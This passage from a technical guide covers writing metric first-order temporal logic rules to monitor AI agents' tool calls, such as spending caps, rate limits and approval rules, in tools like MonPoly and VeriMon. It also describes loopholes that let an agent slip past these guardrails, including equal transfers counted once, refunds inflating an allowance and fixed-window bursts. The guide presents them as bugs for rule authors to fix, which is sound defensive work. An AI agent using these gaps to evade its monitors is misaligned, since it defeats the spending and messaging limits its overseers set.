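| 71 | `paid(n3)` | fine |
| 75 | `pay(n3)` | violation, approval used |

Requiring an approval in the last hour and no revocation in the last hour would wrongly block the payment at minute 70, because the revocation at minute 50 is still in the window even though someone approved the invoice again afterwards. `since` gets the order right unless an approval and its revocation share a time point. In that case the approval stands, because the definition does not require A to be true at j. Giving each event its own time point avoids this.

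Some permissions have no time limit and last until someone ends them. In an example from Kekatos and colleagues, an agent may set a building zone above 28 degrees only in maintenance mode. The violation formula is `setpoint(z, v) and v > 28 and not ((not maint_off()) since maint_on())`. They ran this rule and two timed rules in MonPoly on a 20-event log that they also made. MonPoly flagged the six violating actions and none of the seven compliant ones.

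### Obligations that lie in the future

A guardrail has to decide before a call runs, so its rules are mostly about what has already happened. Dogwood's conditions only look backward, and InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) lists rules about what must eventually happen as a future addition.

MFOTL also has `next`, `until` and `eventually`, the future counterparts of the operators above. The rule "After deleting a record, the agent notifies its owner within an hour" has the violation formula `deleted(r) and not eventually[0,60] notify(r)`. The monitor has to store each deletion and can report a violation only after it reads an event from beyond the deadline. If the agent stops acting, no such event arrives, so a live system needs regular clock events in its trace.

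With recorded logs, by contrast, MonPoly can report a violation that never happened. By default, it adds a final time point far in the future and assumes that nothing else happens before then. If a log ends ten minutes after a deletion and contains no notification, MonPoly reports a violation, although the notification may have gone out a minute after the log ended. Users can turn this default off. MonPoly rejects `eventually` without an upper limit because the monitor could wait forever.

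Blocking cannot repair a missing notification, but software that can perform actions itself could send one. *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* studies enforcers that can both suppress and cause actions. A plain guardrail can still apply pressure if its owner turns the duty into a rule about the past, such as "no new deletions while a notification is overdue":

`delete(r) and exists s. ((not notify(s)) since[61,*) deleted(s))`

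The star means no upper limit. With times in whole minutes, the formula is true if the agent tries to delete something, a record s disappeared at least 61 minutes earlier, and nobody has sent the notification for s. The guardrail can evaluate this immediately.

### Formulas with infinitely many answers

MonPoly accepts only monitorable formulas, those whose violations at each step form a finite set that the monitor can compute. (*On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) uses the word differently, to ask whether a monitor can ever reach a final verdict. In that sense, a duty such as the hourly notification is monitorable for violation but never for satisfaction, because another deletion can always create a new duty.)

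The formula `p(x) and not q(x, y)` is not monitorable. The variable y appears only under the negation, so no table limits its values. For example, if p contains the value 1 and q contains the pair (1, 2), every pair that starts with 1, except (1, 2), makes the formula true.

This happens easily once approvals record who gave them. Suppose Bob approves r7 and the agent deletes it a minute later. The formula `delete(r) and not once[0,60] approve(m, r)` has the answers (r7, Ann), (r7, Carol) and r7 paired with any other string except Bob, because only Bob approved the deletion. A monitor using this formula would report endless violations for a deletion that Bob had approved.

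MonPoly does not try to work out whether a formula's answers are finite. It checks conditions on the formula's form, which come from database query languages. The main ones, as Basin and colleagues list them in their retrospective, concern free variables:

| Form | Condition | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| `not A` on its own | A has no free variables | `not approve(r)` |
| `A and not B` | A contains every free variable of B | `delete(r) and not approve(m, r)` |
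| `A or B` | A and B have the same free variables | `approve(r) or login(u)` |
| `A and v > w` | A contains every variable in the comparison | `delete(r) and v > 500` |
| `A since B`, `(not A) since B` | B contains every free variable of A | `(not revoke(m, r)) since approve(r)` |
| `A until B`, `(not A) until B` | As for `since`, and the interval has an upper limit | `pending(r) until[0,*) done(r)` |

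The single-use rule with revocation satisfies these conditions because it puts both events under one negation. Using `not (paid(n) or revoke(n))` on the left of `since` gives the permitted form `(not A) since B`. The equivalent `not paid(n) and not revoke(n)` is not permitted there, because nothing limits the free variable `n` in `not paid(n)`.

### Repairing a rejected formula

MonPoly's `-check` option tests a formula without running it. If the formula is rejected, the option prints the part that caused the problem and the condition it breaks. Formulas are often rejected because someone entered the policy instead of the violation. For example, `delete(r) implies once[0,60] approve(r)` is true of every record that nobody is deleting, so it has infinitely many answers. The `-negate` option turns it into the violation formula.

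When a variable appears only under a negation, there are two ways to repair the formula, and they produce different rules. One puts `exists` inside the negation:

`delete(r) and not once[0,60] exists m. approve(m, r)`

This flags a deletion that nobody approved, so one approval is enough. The other repair adds a predicate that supplies the missing values. If the trace provides a table `manager(m, r)` of each record's managers at the time of the call, the rule can be:

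`delete(r) and manager(m, r) and not once[0,60] approve(m, r)`

This rule requires approval from every manager and reports anyone who has not approved. If Ann and Bob manage r7 and only Bob has approved, it reports (r7, Ann). The author has to decide which rule the organisation wants, and cannot determine that from the monitor's error message.

Basin and colleagues' description of MonPoly shows how easy it is to confuse `forall` and `exists`. In their example, a manager must approve each published report within six days. Their first formula has `forall m` in front, which, taken literally, requires approval from every possible value of m, so no report could satisfy it. MonPoly's automatic rewriting fails on this formula, so they write a replacement by hand with `exists m` inside the negation. The replacement captures the rule they describe in words, but it is not equivalent to the first formula.

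Other rejected formulas have finitely many answers but the wrong form. An example, adapted from the retrospective, is `act(u) and (holds(u, r) since open(r))`, which means that user u acts now and has held record r at every event since someone opened it. The `since` part breaks the condition in the table because u appears only to the left of `since`. When someone opens r, there are no later events to check, so every possible u satisfies that part. The whole formula still has finitely many answers because `act(u)` limits u to the users who are acting.

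Basin and colleagues describe a tool, MFOTL2RANF, that translates such formulas automatically. For this formula it produces three cases, depending on where the values of u come from, and the result is much longer and harder to read. They leave open whether the translation can cover inequalities and sums, so it can't yet be used for a rule like R1. Changing what the trace records is often simpler. If the trace marks the start and end of each hold, `(not release(u, r)) since hold(u, r)` expresses "u now holds r" and satisfies the conditions.

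Researchers have also relaxed the conditions. *Relaxing safety for metric first-order temporal logic via dynamic free variables* (Huerta y Munive, 2022) defines a larger set of formulas that still guarantees finite tables, with a machine-checked proof that the extended monitor gives correct answers. *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008) had already shown how to allow unrestricted negation by representing tables, including infinite ones, as automata. MonPoly uses finite tables because the automata are significantly slower.

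The check also catches some plain mistakes. If someone mistypes a variable in R4 and writes `delete(r) and not once[0,60] approve(s)`, MonPoly rejects the formula because nothing limits s. But the check accepts all four versions of R4 compared earlier, including the one that lets an old approval of any record authorise every later deletion.

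## Writing spending caps and rate limits that count correctly

Plain MFOTL has no operator for the sum in R1 or the count in R2. Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2015), in *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations*, added such operators, modelled on those in the database language SQL. Some earlier monitors could already add up values over a trace, but not separately for each user or account. Their main example is a fraud rule that lets a user withdraw at most 10,000 dollars from a credit card account in 31 days. With times in days, the violation formula in MonPoly's notation is:

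`(s <- SUM a; u once[0,31) withdraw(u, a)) and s > 10000`

- `once[0,31) withdraw(u, a)` sets the window. It gives a table of users and amounts from the last 31 days.
- `u`, after the semicolon, is the grouping variable. The monitor splits the table into one group per user.
- `SUM a` adds up the amounts within each group.
- `s` is the name of the result.

The result is a new table with one total per user, and `s > 10000` keeps only the users over the cap. An SQL query would group and sum the same way, but someone would first have to build the table of the last 31 days. `CNT` (count), `MIN`, `MAX` and `AVG` follow the same pattern.

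### Three equal transfers that count as one

With times in minutes, the same pattern gives this formula for R1:

`(s <- SUM v; a once[0,1440) transfer(a, v)) and s > 5000`

By minute 30 of the running trace, the agent has requested three transfers of 2,000 each from account A and one of 4,000 from account B. The totals should be 6,000 and 4,000, but this formula gives 2,000 for A. The part after the semicolon lists each pair of account and amount that occurred in the window only once, even if it occurred several times, so the table has just two rows, (A, 2000) and (B, 4000).

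Every transfer from A in the trace is for 2,000, so an agent could keep repeating the transfer without A ever reaching the cap. Transfers of 2,000, 2,001 and 2,002 would add up correctly, so a test with varied amounts would not reveal the mistake.

Basin and colleagues show the same effect with a user called Bob, who withdraws 9 and 3 at time 5 and another 3 at time 8. At time 8 the formula gives 12, although Bob has withdrawn 15. They fix this by adding the timestamp to each row, replacing `withdraw(u, a)` with `withdraw(u, a) and ts(t)`, where `ts(t)` is true when t is the current timestamp. The rows are now (Bob, 9, 5), (Bob, 3, 5) and (Bob, 3, 8), and the total is 15. `SUM` adds an amount once for every row that contains it, so any extra column that makes the rows distinct is enough.

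Timestamps do not help when two equal withdrawals share one. MonPoly has a built-in predicate for this case, `tp(i)`, which is true when i is the number of the current time point. In an example from their description of MonPoly, Basin and colleagues have Alice withdraw 6,000 on day 10 and 6,000 on day 30, and MonPoly reports a total of 12,000. Without `tp(i)` the total would have been 6,000, with no violation. The corrected R1 is:

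`(s <- SUM v; a once[0,1440) (transfer(a, v) and tp(i))) and s > 5000`

If we number the events of the running trace from zero, the rows at minute 30 are (A, 2000, 1), (B, 4000, 3), (A, 2000, 4) and (A, 2000, 6). The totals are 6,000 for A and 4,000 for B, and the monitor reports A. If the brackets leave `tp(i)` outside `once`, as in `(once[0,1440) transfer(a, v)) and tp(i)`, i is the current time point in every row, so A's three transfers become a single row and its total falls back to 2,000.

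Two equal transfers within one time point still count once, because the events of a time point also form a table. It is safer to log each call's identifier, which Anthropic's tool-call format already supplies, and write `transfer(c, a, v)`. The identifier also prevents the double counting that occurs with `tp(i)` when the logging software delivers the same event twice.

### Why the logic drops duplicates

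SQL keeps duplicate rows unless the query specifies DISTINCT. A logic could also keep duplicates if each formula had a multiplicity, the number of times it is true, instead of being true or false. Basin and colleagues decided against this because standard laws of logic would no longer hold.

The multiplicity of `A or B` could be the sum of the multiplicities of `A` and `B` or the larger of them. With the sum, `A or A` counts twice as much as `A`, so simplifying `A or A` to `A` would change a total even though the two are logically equivalent.

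Using the larger value for `or` causes a different problem, because formulas that are equivalent in ordinary logic can have different multiplicities. Suppose p is true only of 1 and q only of 2, each once. Then `exists x. (p(x) or q(x))` has multiplicity 2, one for each value of x, while `(exists x. p(x)) or (exists x. q(x))` has multiplicity 1. Negation is harder still, because it is unclear how many times Bob did not withdraw money.

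MonPoly uses logical equivalences to rewrite a formula into a form it can monitor, so it matters that they hold. Preserving them requires whoever writes a formula to remember to include the identifier, and MonPoly's check accepts formulas that omit it.

### Which calls use up the limit

R1's interval starts at zero, so its total already includes the pending transfer. If the interval started at one minute, the total would leave that transfer out, and a transfer of any size would pass as long as the earlier total was under the cap. AWS documents that its gateway also includes the call awaiting a decision when a condition counts an action. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) instead adds the pending amount explicitly, in an example rule that denies a transfer if the team's spending over 24 hours plus the pending amount exceeds the team's limit. Both approaches work, but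 adding the pending amount to a total that already includes it counts the transfer twice.

R1 as written also counts requests that the guardrail blocked. To count only money that moved, the trace needs a second predicate, `transferred(a, v)`, for completed transfers. The formula then combines the completed transfers in the window with the pending one:

`(s <- SUM v; a ((once[0,1440) (transferred(a, v) and tp(i))) or (transfer(a, v) and tp(i)))) and s > 5000`

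The table gives the total for the account in each pending call, assuming that every permitted transfer completes within the same minute.

| Minute | Pending transfer | Completed plus pending | All requests | Completed plus pending, without `tp(i)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A, 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 10 | B, 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 20 | A, 2,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| 30 | A, 2,000 | 6,000, violation | 6,000, violation | 2,000 |
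| 1450 | A, 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000, violation | 2,000 |

The first two ways of counting differ only at minute 1450, when the blocked request from minute 30 is still inside the window. If an agent kept retrying a refused payment, every retry would add another 2,000 to the total and prolong the block. The owner may want this behavior in a rate limit meant to slow down a persistent agent.

AWS's gateway records a `request` event only for authorised calls, so a sum over requests leaves out refused transfers but includes those still running. As with single-use approvals, this stops parallel calls from jointly exceeding the limit, but a transfer that the bank later rejects still counts towards it.

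AWS's example of a spending cap uses `tp` for the same reason as MonPoly, but it adds up all transfers in the session, whichever account they come from. Turning it into R1 means also requiring that the recorded source account match the one in the pending call. The totals restart from zero in each new session. AWS also limits each window to 24 hours, which is just long enough for R1 but too short for the 31-day withdrawal rule.

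### Accounts with no total

An account with no matching events has no total. Under the definition in Basin and colleagues, a formula with a grouping variable returns rows only for groups with at least one match. Otherwise it would have to return a total of zero for every possible account name, and there are infinitely many. Without a grouping variable there is only one total, so `SUM` and `CNT` return zero when nothing matches.

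This causes trouble if someone translates "spent so far plus the pending amount" directly into MFOTL:

`transfer(a, v) and (s <- SUM w; a once[0,1440) (transferred(a, w) and tp(i))) and s + v > 5000`

If the account has made no transfer in the last 24 hours, the sum has no row for it and the whole formula is false, so the first transfer passes whatever its size. The version with `or` avoids this because the pending transfer adds a row to its own group.

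Rules that set a minimum can fail in the same way. Suppose a deletion needs approval from two different managers within the hour:

`delete(r) and (n <- CNT m; r once[0,60] approve(m, r)) and n < 2`

The formula catches a deletion with one approval but misses a deletion with none, because an unapproved record has no row with n = 0. The author should instead ask whether a sufficient count exists and negate that:

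`delete(r) and not exists n. ((n <- CNT m; r once[0,60] approve(m, r)) and n >= 2)`

A test suite for a minimum therefore needs a case with no events at all, as well as one that falls just short.

### Emails, deliveries and recipients

R2 limits the agent to three emails in any ten minutes. One email to several people puts several rows into the `email` table, so the formula has to ignore the recipients:

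`(n <- CNT i once[0,10) ((exists r. email(r)) and tp(i))) and n > 3`

The limit covers the whole agent, so there is no grouping variable. The count never exceeds one in the running trace. The email at minute 25 is exactly ten minutes old at minute 35, so `[0,10)` excludes it.

Small changes to the formula produce different limits. Suppose the agent sends one email to Ann and Bob, then two more to Ann alone, all within ten minutes.

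| What the limit covers | Counted variable and formula inside `once[0,10)` | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | `CNT i` with `(exists r. email(r)) and tp(i)` | 3 |
| Copies delivered | `CNT i` with `email(r) and tp(i)` | 4 |
| Different recipients | `CNT r` with `email(r)` | 2 |

A limit on emails does little to stop a mass mailing, since one email can go to a thousand people. A limit on distinct recipients stops that, but still lets the agent email the same person a thousand times.

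A count of recipients should drop duplicates, and including an identifier would make it wrong by counting repeats separately. The two-manager rule should also drop duplicates, so that two approvals from Ann count as one. According to InfoQ, Dogwood has separate operators for counting events (`count_within`) and different values (`count_distinct_within`). The distinction is easy to miss on AWS's gateway, where one example requires two earlier events before it permits a call. AWS warns that this `count` cannot establish that the events came from different callers, so it cannot serve as approval by two people.

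### Refunds

If account A sends 5,000 and the recipient returns it, the owner has to decide whether A may send another 5,000 that day. R1 as written ignores refunds, which is the cautious reading. Subtracting refunds from the sum would give the allowance back, but the total is wrong when the payment leaves the window before its refund does.

For example, the agent sends 5,000 at minute 0 and gets a full refund at minute 1000. By minute 1500, the payment has left the window but the refund hasn't, so the total is minus 5,000. The agent could then send 10,000 without breaking a cap of 5,000.

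Removing the refunded payment from the sum avoids this. With call identifiers, the formula inside `SUM` becomes `(once[0,1440) transferred(c, a, v)) and not once refunded(c)`, combined with the pending transfer as before. Each refund then cancels only its own payment. For partial refunds, the trace must also record how much of each payment was refunded.

### "Reaches" and "exceeds"

R1 allows a total of exactly 5,000, so the violation is `s > 5000`. AWS's cap forbids a transfer that would bring the total to 3,000 or more, so with transfers of 1,000, the gateway allows two and denies the third. The rate limit in the same guide uses `n > 3`, so it allows the third call and denies the fourth. An author who copies both of the guide's examples will get a rate limit that allows its stated number and a spending cap that doesn't.

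The same slip appears in Basin and colleagues' description of MonPoly. Their stated rule is that withdrawals must not exceed 10,000 in 30 days. The printed formula requires a total below 10,000, while the tool's formula file accepts exactly 10,000. The file also changes the window from `[0,30)` to `[0,30]`, so it counts a withdrawal exactly 30 days old. Both formulas give the same verdicts on the sample log because no total there is exactly 10,000. To catch such differences, a test needs a total exactly at the limit and an event exactly at the edge of the window.

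### Sliding and fixed windows

The windows described so far are all sliding windows. Many rate limiters use fixed windows, which divide time into set intervals and restart the count at zero in each one. Cloudflare's gateway for AI traffic lets users choose either type, according to its *Rate limiting* documentation.

Suppose an agent sends emails at minutes 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. Fixed ten-minute buckets run from 0 to 9 and from 10 to 19, so each holds three emails, which is within the limit, and all six pass. With R2's sliding window, the email at minute 10 would be the fourth in ten minutes, so the guardrail blocks it. If blocked emails do not count, the agent can send its next email at minute 17, when the email from minute 7 leaves the window. Fixed buckets can let through twice the limit in a short burst, as a midnight reset would for R1.

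PromptGate's *Rate Limits*, the documentation for a smaller gateway, gives an example in which a fixed-window limit of one request per minute allows requests at both 13:59:55 and 14:00:05. It says sliding windows are more accurate but use more resources, and that fixed windows are fine for most gateway uses. That is reasonable when the limit protects a server from overload, because briefly doubling the request rate does little harm. Fixed windows are harder to accept for payments, since the extra money may not be recoverable.

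Gateways may also restrict the window length. AWS's *Rate limit metrics* lists only seconds and minutes for the gateway's built-in request limits, so R2 needs a temporal policy on that gateway.

Some rules do follow the calendar, such as a contract that sets a budget for each day. A sliding window would be too strict for them, because it would count yesterday evening's payments against this morning's budget. InfoQ lists windows tied to clock time as a planned addition to Dogwood. In MFOTL the author can record the date d with each transfer and group by account and date:

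`(s <- SUM v; a, d once[0,1440) (transfer(a, v, d) and tp(i))) and s > 5000`

Here the date separates one day's budget from the next, and the interval only has to reach back to the start of the day.

Kekatos and colleagues tested a sliding rate limit in MonPoly. Their rule T2 allows at most two actuations of a device, such as opening a valve, within six hours. With times in hours, the violation formula is:

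`(c <- CNT s; d (once[0,6] actuate(d, s))) and c >= 3`

The researchers wrote the six-call log themselves. The grouping variable d is the device. The other argument, s, is 1, 2 and 3 in the first three calls, so it works as an identifier. If s were the device's new setting, repeating a setting would not raise the count.

| Hour | Calls in the last six hours | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | fine |
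| 2 | 2 | fine |
| 5 | 3 | violation |
| 30 | 1 | fine |
| 33 | 2 | fine |
| 40 | 1 | fine |

Kekatos and colleagues describe the later calls as more than six hours apart, but those at hours 30 and 33 are three hours apart. MonPoly's verdict is still correct, since the rule allows two calls. Fixed six-hour buckets starting at hour 0 would also have caught the first burst. But if the same three calls had come an hour later, at hours 1, 3 and 6, the last would have fallen into a new bucket and all three would have passed.

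## How a monitor evaluates a rule, and what that costs

MonPoly and VeriMon keep only the part of the history that can still affect a verdict. If a monitor stored the whole trace and searched it at every call, each check would take longer the longer the agent had been running. For one agent and a 24-hour window, the reduced history should take a few megabytes of memory, and each check a few milliseconds. Memory use and checking time become serious problems when thousands of agents share one history, or when a rule has no time limit.

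### Formulas as operations on tables

The monitor evaluates a formula from the inside out. For each subformula, it computes a table of the values that make that subformula true at the current time point. Each operator then combines these tables much as a database query would.

| Formula | Database operation | Resulting rows |
|---|---|---|
| `A and B` | Join | Combinations of a row from A and a row from B that agree on their shared variables |
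| `A and not B` | Antijoin | Rows of A that match no row of B |
| `A or B` | Union | Rows of either table |
| `A and v > w` | Selection | Rows of A that satisfy the comparison |
| `exists x. A` | Projection | Rows of A without the column x and without duplicates |
| `s <- SUM v; a A` | Group-by | One total for each value of a |

The rule that every manager of a record must approve its deletion had this violation formula:

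`delete(r) and manager(m, r) and not once[0,60] approve(m, r)`

Suppose Ann and Bob manage r7 and Carol manages r8. Bob has approved the deletion of r7, and the agent now tries to delete it.

1. The table for `delete(r)` contains r7. The table for `manager(m, r)` contains (Ann, r7), (Bob, r7) and (Carol, r8).
2. The join keeps the managers of r7, which gives (Ann, r7) and (Bob, r7).
3. The table for `once[0,60] approve(m, r)` contains (Bob, r7).
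4. The antijoin removes that row and leaves (Ann, r7), which the monitor reports.

With `exists m` in front of the formula, a projection would drop the manager's name and the report would be just r7.

The operations listed in the table need no memory because they use only tables from the current time point. The monitor stores state only for the temporal operators, separately for each one in a formula.

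### What `since` has to remember

Basin, Dardinier and colleagues, in *A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic*, describe how VeriMon updates `A since[a,b] B`. The state is a list of tables, one per timestamp. Each table holds the values for which B was true at that timestamp and A has been true ever since. A new time point triggers three steps:

1. Drop the tables that are more than b old.
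2. Join each remaining table with the current table for A. This removes the values for which A has just become false. For `(not A) since B`, the monitor uses an antijoin instead.
3. Add the current rows of B, either as a new table or, if the timestamp has not changed, to the newest one.

The answer is the union of all tables whose age is at least *a*. If *a* is greater than zero, the monitor also has to store tables that are not yet old enough to include.

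The condition for an approval that someone can revoke, `(not revoke(n)) since[0,60] approve(n)`, goes through these states:

| Minute | Event | Stored tables afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | `approve(n3)` | minute 40: n3 |
| 45 | `approve(n4)` | minute 40: n3; minute 45: n4 |
| 50 | `revoke(n3)` | minute 45: n4 |
| 65 | `approve(n3)` | minute 45: n4; minute 65: n3 |
| 110 | any other event | minute 65: n3 |

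The monitor does not need to store the revocation, because it has already removed the approval that the revocation cancelled. An approval survives a revocation at the same time point because the monitor filters the old tables before it adds the new rows. For `once`, there is nothing to filter, so the monitor skips the second step.

### R1 on the running trace

With call identifiers, the version of R1 that counts completed transfers plus the pending one is:

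`(s <- SUM v; a ((once[0,1440) transferred(c, a, v)) or transfer(c, a, v))) and s > 5000`

The only temporal operator is `once`, so the state consists of completed transfers from the last 24 hours. In the table, c1 to c5 are the five requested transfers, and we again assume that permitted transfers complete within the same minute.

| Minute | Pending transfer | Stored transfers in the window | Totals including the pending transfer | Stored afterwards |
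|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | c1: A, 2,000 | none | A 2,000 | c1 |
| 10 | c2: B, 4,000 | c1 | A 2,000; B 4,000 | c1, c2 |
| 20 | c3: A, 2,000 | c1, c2 | A 4,000; B 4,000 | c1, c2, c3 |
| 30 | c4: A, 2,000 | c1, c2, c3 | A 6,000; B 4,000 | c1, c2, c3 |
| 1450 | c5: A, 2,000 | c3 | A 4,000 | c3, c5 |

At minute 30, the union of the three stored rows and the pending one has four rows. The group-by sums them to 6,000 for A and 4,000 for B, and the selection keeps only A. The guardrail blocks c4, so no `transferred` event follows and c4 never enters the state.

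The monitor drops two rows at minute 1450. Transfer c2 is exactly 1,440 minutes old, and the interval excludes its endpoint. Transfer c1 expired five minutes earlier, but its row stayed in memory because the monitor runs only when an event arrives. Expired rows can take up memory between events, but they cannot change a verdict because the monitor drops them before it computes the next one.

### How many rows a window holds

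The size of the state depends on how often matching events occur and how far back the rule looks. If events match at a steady rate, the number of rows is that rate multiplied by the length of the window. One completed transfer per second for 24 hours gives 86,400 rows. The table assumes 100 bytes per row, enough for an identifier, an account, an amount and a timestamp in a compact format.

| Rule | What the monitor stores | Rows at one matching event per second | Memory |
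|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | Emails from the last 10 minutes | 600 | 60 kB |
| R4 | Approvals from the last hour | 3,600 | 360 kB |
| R1 | Transfers from the last 24 hours | 86,400 | 8.6 MB |
| Withdrawal cap over 31 days | Withdrawals from the last 31 days | 2.7 million | 270 MB |

A less compact implementation could need ten times as much memory, which would still be 86 MB for R1. The estimate is high for most agents, because the monitor stores only events that match the rule. If one call in a hundred is a transfer, it stores 864 rows for R1.

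Blocking calls can further limit the state a monitor stores. If the guardrail blocks any email that would be the fourth, and R2 counts only sent emails, the table for R2 never has more than three rows. If no transfer is smaller than 10, an account that stays within 5,000 has at most 500 transfers in the window. A monitor that only reports violations doesn't have these limits, and its tables grow fastest when an agent is misbehaving.

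A monitor can also store less when values repeat. If someone approves the same record five times in an hour, R4 needs only the latest approval, because the earlier ones expire first. The monitor can therefore store one timestamp per record instead of a row for each approval. This doesn't work for R1, because its identifiers are there to keep equal transfers separate. If times are in whole minutes, though, a custom implementation could store one subtotal per account and minute. A day's history would then fit in 1,440 numbers per account, however many transfers there were, but the monitor could no longer recognise a duplicate event or remove a refunded payment.

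### Tables that never shrink

The rule "email only addresses that the agent has looked up in the contact list" has the violation formula `email(r) and not once lookup_contact(r)`. Because `once` has no time limit here, the monitor can never discard a lookup. It can merge repeated lookups of the same address, so the table grows with the number of distinct contacts looked up. A firm with 50,000 contacts would need 50,000 rows, or 5 MB, and the table would then grow only if the firm added contacts. If each lookup also carried its own identifier, the table would grow with every lookup and could reach 31.5 million rows, or about 3 GB, after a year at one lookup per second.

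R3 also has no time limit, and outsiders control how fast its table grows. A single untrusted page can list thousands of addresses, and the monitor has to store all of them. Ending a session clears the table, but an agent in a new session could then email an address it learned from an untrusted page in the old one. An interval such as 30 days also limits memory, but it changes the rule too.

*A Scalable Querying Scheme for Memory-efficient Runtime Models with History* (Sakizloglou, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2020) describes software that stores the history of a running system, automatically computes how far back a query can reach, and deletes past elements that no later query can use. In the paper's example from a simulated hospital, patients must receive antibiotics within an hour of sepsis triage.

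The same calculation helps decide how much of a raw log to keep, for example to rebuild a monitor's tables after a crash. Nested windows add up, so the formula `once[0,60] (approve(r) and once[0,1440] request(r))` can depend on a request made 1,500 minutes ago, and a log that covers only the last day would be too short. If a rule has an unbounded `once`, log entries can't safely be deleted based on age alone.

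### Keeping totals instead of recomputing them

The simplest way to evaluate R1 is to collect all rows in the window and add up their amounts at every transfer. Doubling the transfer rate then doubles both the number of evaluations and the number of rows in each, so the work per second quadruples. A monitor that keeps a running total for each account does much less work. It updates a total only twice per transfer, adding the amount when the transfer completes and subtracting it when the transfer leaves the window.

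The table compares the two methods for one evaluation per transfer, assuming that a computer can add up ten million rows per second.

| Transfers per second | Rows in the window | Computing time per second of trace, with recomputation | Updates per second, with running totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86,400 | 0.009 seconds | 2 |
| 10 | 864,000 | 0.86 seconds | 20 |
| 100 | 8.64 million | 86 seconds | 200 |

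Recomputation is fast enough for one transfer per second, but it takes up most of a processor core at ten per second and cannot keep up at a hundred. Running totals reduce the processing time but not the memory use, because the monitor still has to store each amount and when to subtract it. Amounts should be in whole cents, because repeatedly adding and subtracting floating-point numbers accumulates rounding errors.

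A monitor can update a count or a sum by subtracting what leaves the window, but it can't find the next largest value that way when the maximum leaves. One solution is to split the rows into an older and a newer stack. Each row also stores the maximum of itself and everything below it in its stack, so the maximum of the window is the larger of the two stored on the top rows. New rows go on top of the newer stack, and expired ones come off the top of the older stack. When the older stack is empty, the monitor moves all the newer rows over and recomputes their maximums. Each row moves only once, so the average time per event is constant, although an occasional call has to wait for the whole move.

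Basin, Dardinier and colleagues use a similar idea for `since` in VeriMon+, an extended version of VeriMon. A plain implementation combines all stored tables at every time point, even if almost nothing has changed. A sliding-window algorithm instead updates the previous result with the rows that have entered or left. For an aggregation, however, their evaluation function takes the whole table from the subformula and groups it again. A monitor can therefore evaluate R4 quickly and still recompute R1 from scratch.

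### The order of joins

Joins become expensive when an intermediate table is much larger than the final answer. Suppose a firm forbids an agent to open a document that has gone to a client with whom the agent has a conflict of interest:

`(once opened(a, d)) and (once sent(d, c)) and conflict(a, c)`

If 1,000 agents have opened the staff handbook and the firm has sent it to 1,000 clients, joining the first two tables gives a million rows. If the `conflict` table has 1,000 rows, the final answer has at most 1,000. Starting with `conflict` avoids the large intermediate result here, but for other data every order that joins two tables at a time can produce one.

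A multi-way join picks values for one variable at a time and checks them against every table that contains that variable. With three tables of 1,000 rows, the worst case for this formula falls from a million rows to about 32,000 (1,000 to the power of 1.5). Basin, Dardinier and colleagues added this method to VeriMon+ and extended it to antijoins, so an `and not` can also remove rows early.

Guardrail rules usually avoid large joins because they begin with the pending call. In R4, `delete(r)` normally has a single row, and a monitor with an index on its approvals can look up that record directly. The conflict rule could begin with the document the agent is trying to open, and would then check one agent and one document instead of every pair in the history.

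### Splitting the trace among several monitors

Another option is to run several copies of a monitor, each on part of the trace. In *Scalable Online First-Order Monitoring*, Schneider, Basin and colleagues built a system that divides events by their data values and sends them to unmodified copies of MonPoly or DejaVu. They used a proof assistant to check that the combined output equals that of a single monitor. This method creates only as many slices as there are monitors, whereas Roşu and Chen's per-record slicing creates one for every binding.

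R4 is easy to split because `delete(r)` and `approve(r)` both contain the record. With ten monitors, the system can compute a number from 0 to 9 from each record's name and send all events about that record to the monitor with that number. R1 can be split by account in the same way, because no account's total depends on another account, although the logic in the paper has no sums. R2 has one count for the whole agent, so it can only be split by agent.

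The conflict rule is harder because no variable appears in all three predicates. Schneider and colleagues adapt a database technique called the hypercube algorithm. With eight monitors, each can have three labels of 0 or 1, one each for the agent, the document and the client. An `opened(a, d)` event determines the first two labels, and the system sends it to both monitors that have them. Events for the other two predicates also go to two monitors each, so each monitor receives a quarter of the events instead of an eighth.

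Splitting the work among monitors helps less when the data is uneven. If one account makes 80% of all transfers, its monitor does 80% of the work, however many other monitors there are. Schneider and colleagues handle very frequent values separately, but the system has to know those values in advance. This would not be enough for R1, because all of an account's transfers count toward the same total, and splitting them would require another step to add up the partial totals.

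### Sets as decision diagrams

DejaVu and Reelay, a monitoring library, store sets of values as binary decision diagrams instead of rows in a table. The monitor gives each new value a number. To check whether a value is in a set, it follows a graph that branches on the number's binary digits until it reaches "in the set" or "not in the set". Identical parts of the graph are stored only once. The monitor gets the complement of a set by swapping the two final answers, so `not approve(r)` takes no more space than `approve(r)`. A table for `not approve(r)` would be infinite, which is why MonPoly rejects that formula on its own.

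Storing the sets as diagrams saves memory when the sets have a regular structure, but the diagrams can grow quickly when a rule also has time limits. *Reelay* (Ulus, 2026) compares the tool of that name with DejaVu on 12 rules with data values. Six of the rules have no time limits. Both tools use the same method for these, and Reelay was faster on all six. For rules with time limits, DejaVu also encodes time in the diagrams, whereas Reelay handles it separately. Three versions of one rule about access had increasingly long time limits. DejaVu took 13.7 microseconds per event on the first version and 99.2 on the second, and failed to finish the third. Reelay took 5.4, 6.1 and 6.5 microseconds per event.

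Basin, Dardinier and colleagues call the performance of DejaVu and MonPoly incomparable, meaning neither is faster on every rule. The diagrams also don't help with R1, because its rows have to stay separate and its totals need arithmetic.

### When memory need not depend on the event rate

A monitor can use even less memory when a rule has no data values. Consider `once[0,60] approved`, where `approved` is a yes-or-no fact. With times in whole minutes, the monitor needs at most one bit for each minute in the window, however many approvals occurred in that minute. Basin, Bhatt and colleagues call a monitor almost event-rate independent if its memory use grows only logarithmically with the number of events per unit of time. Their tool Aerial achieves this for metric temporal logic, which has time limits but no variables.

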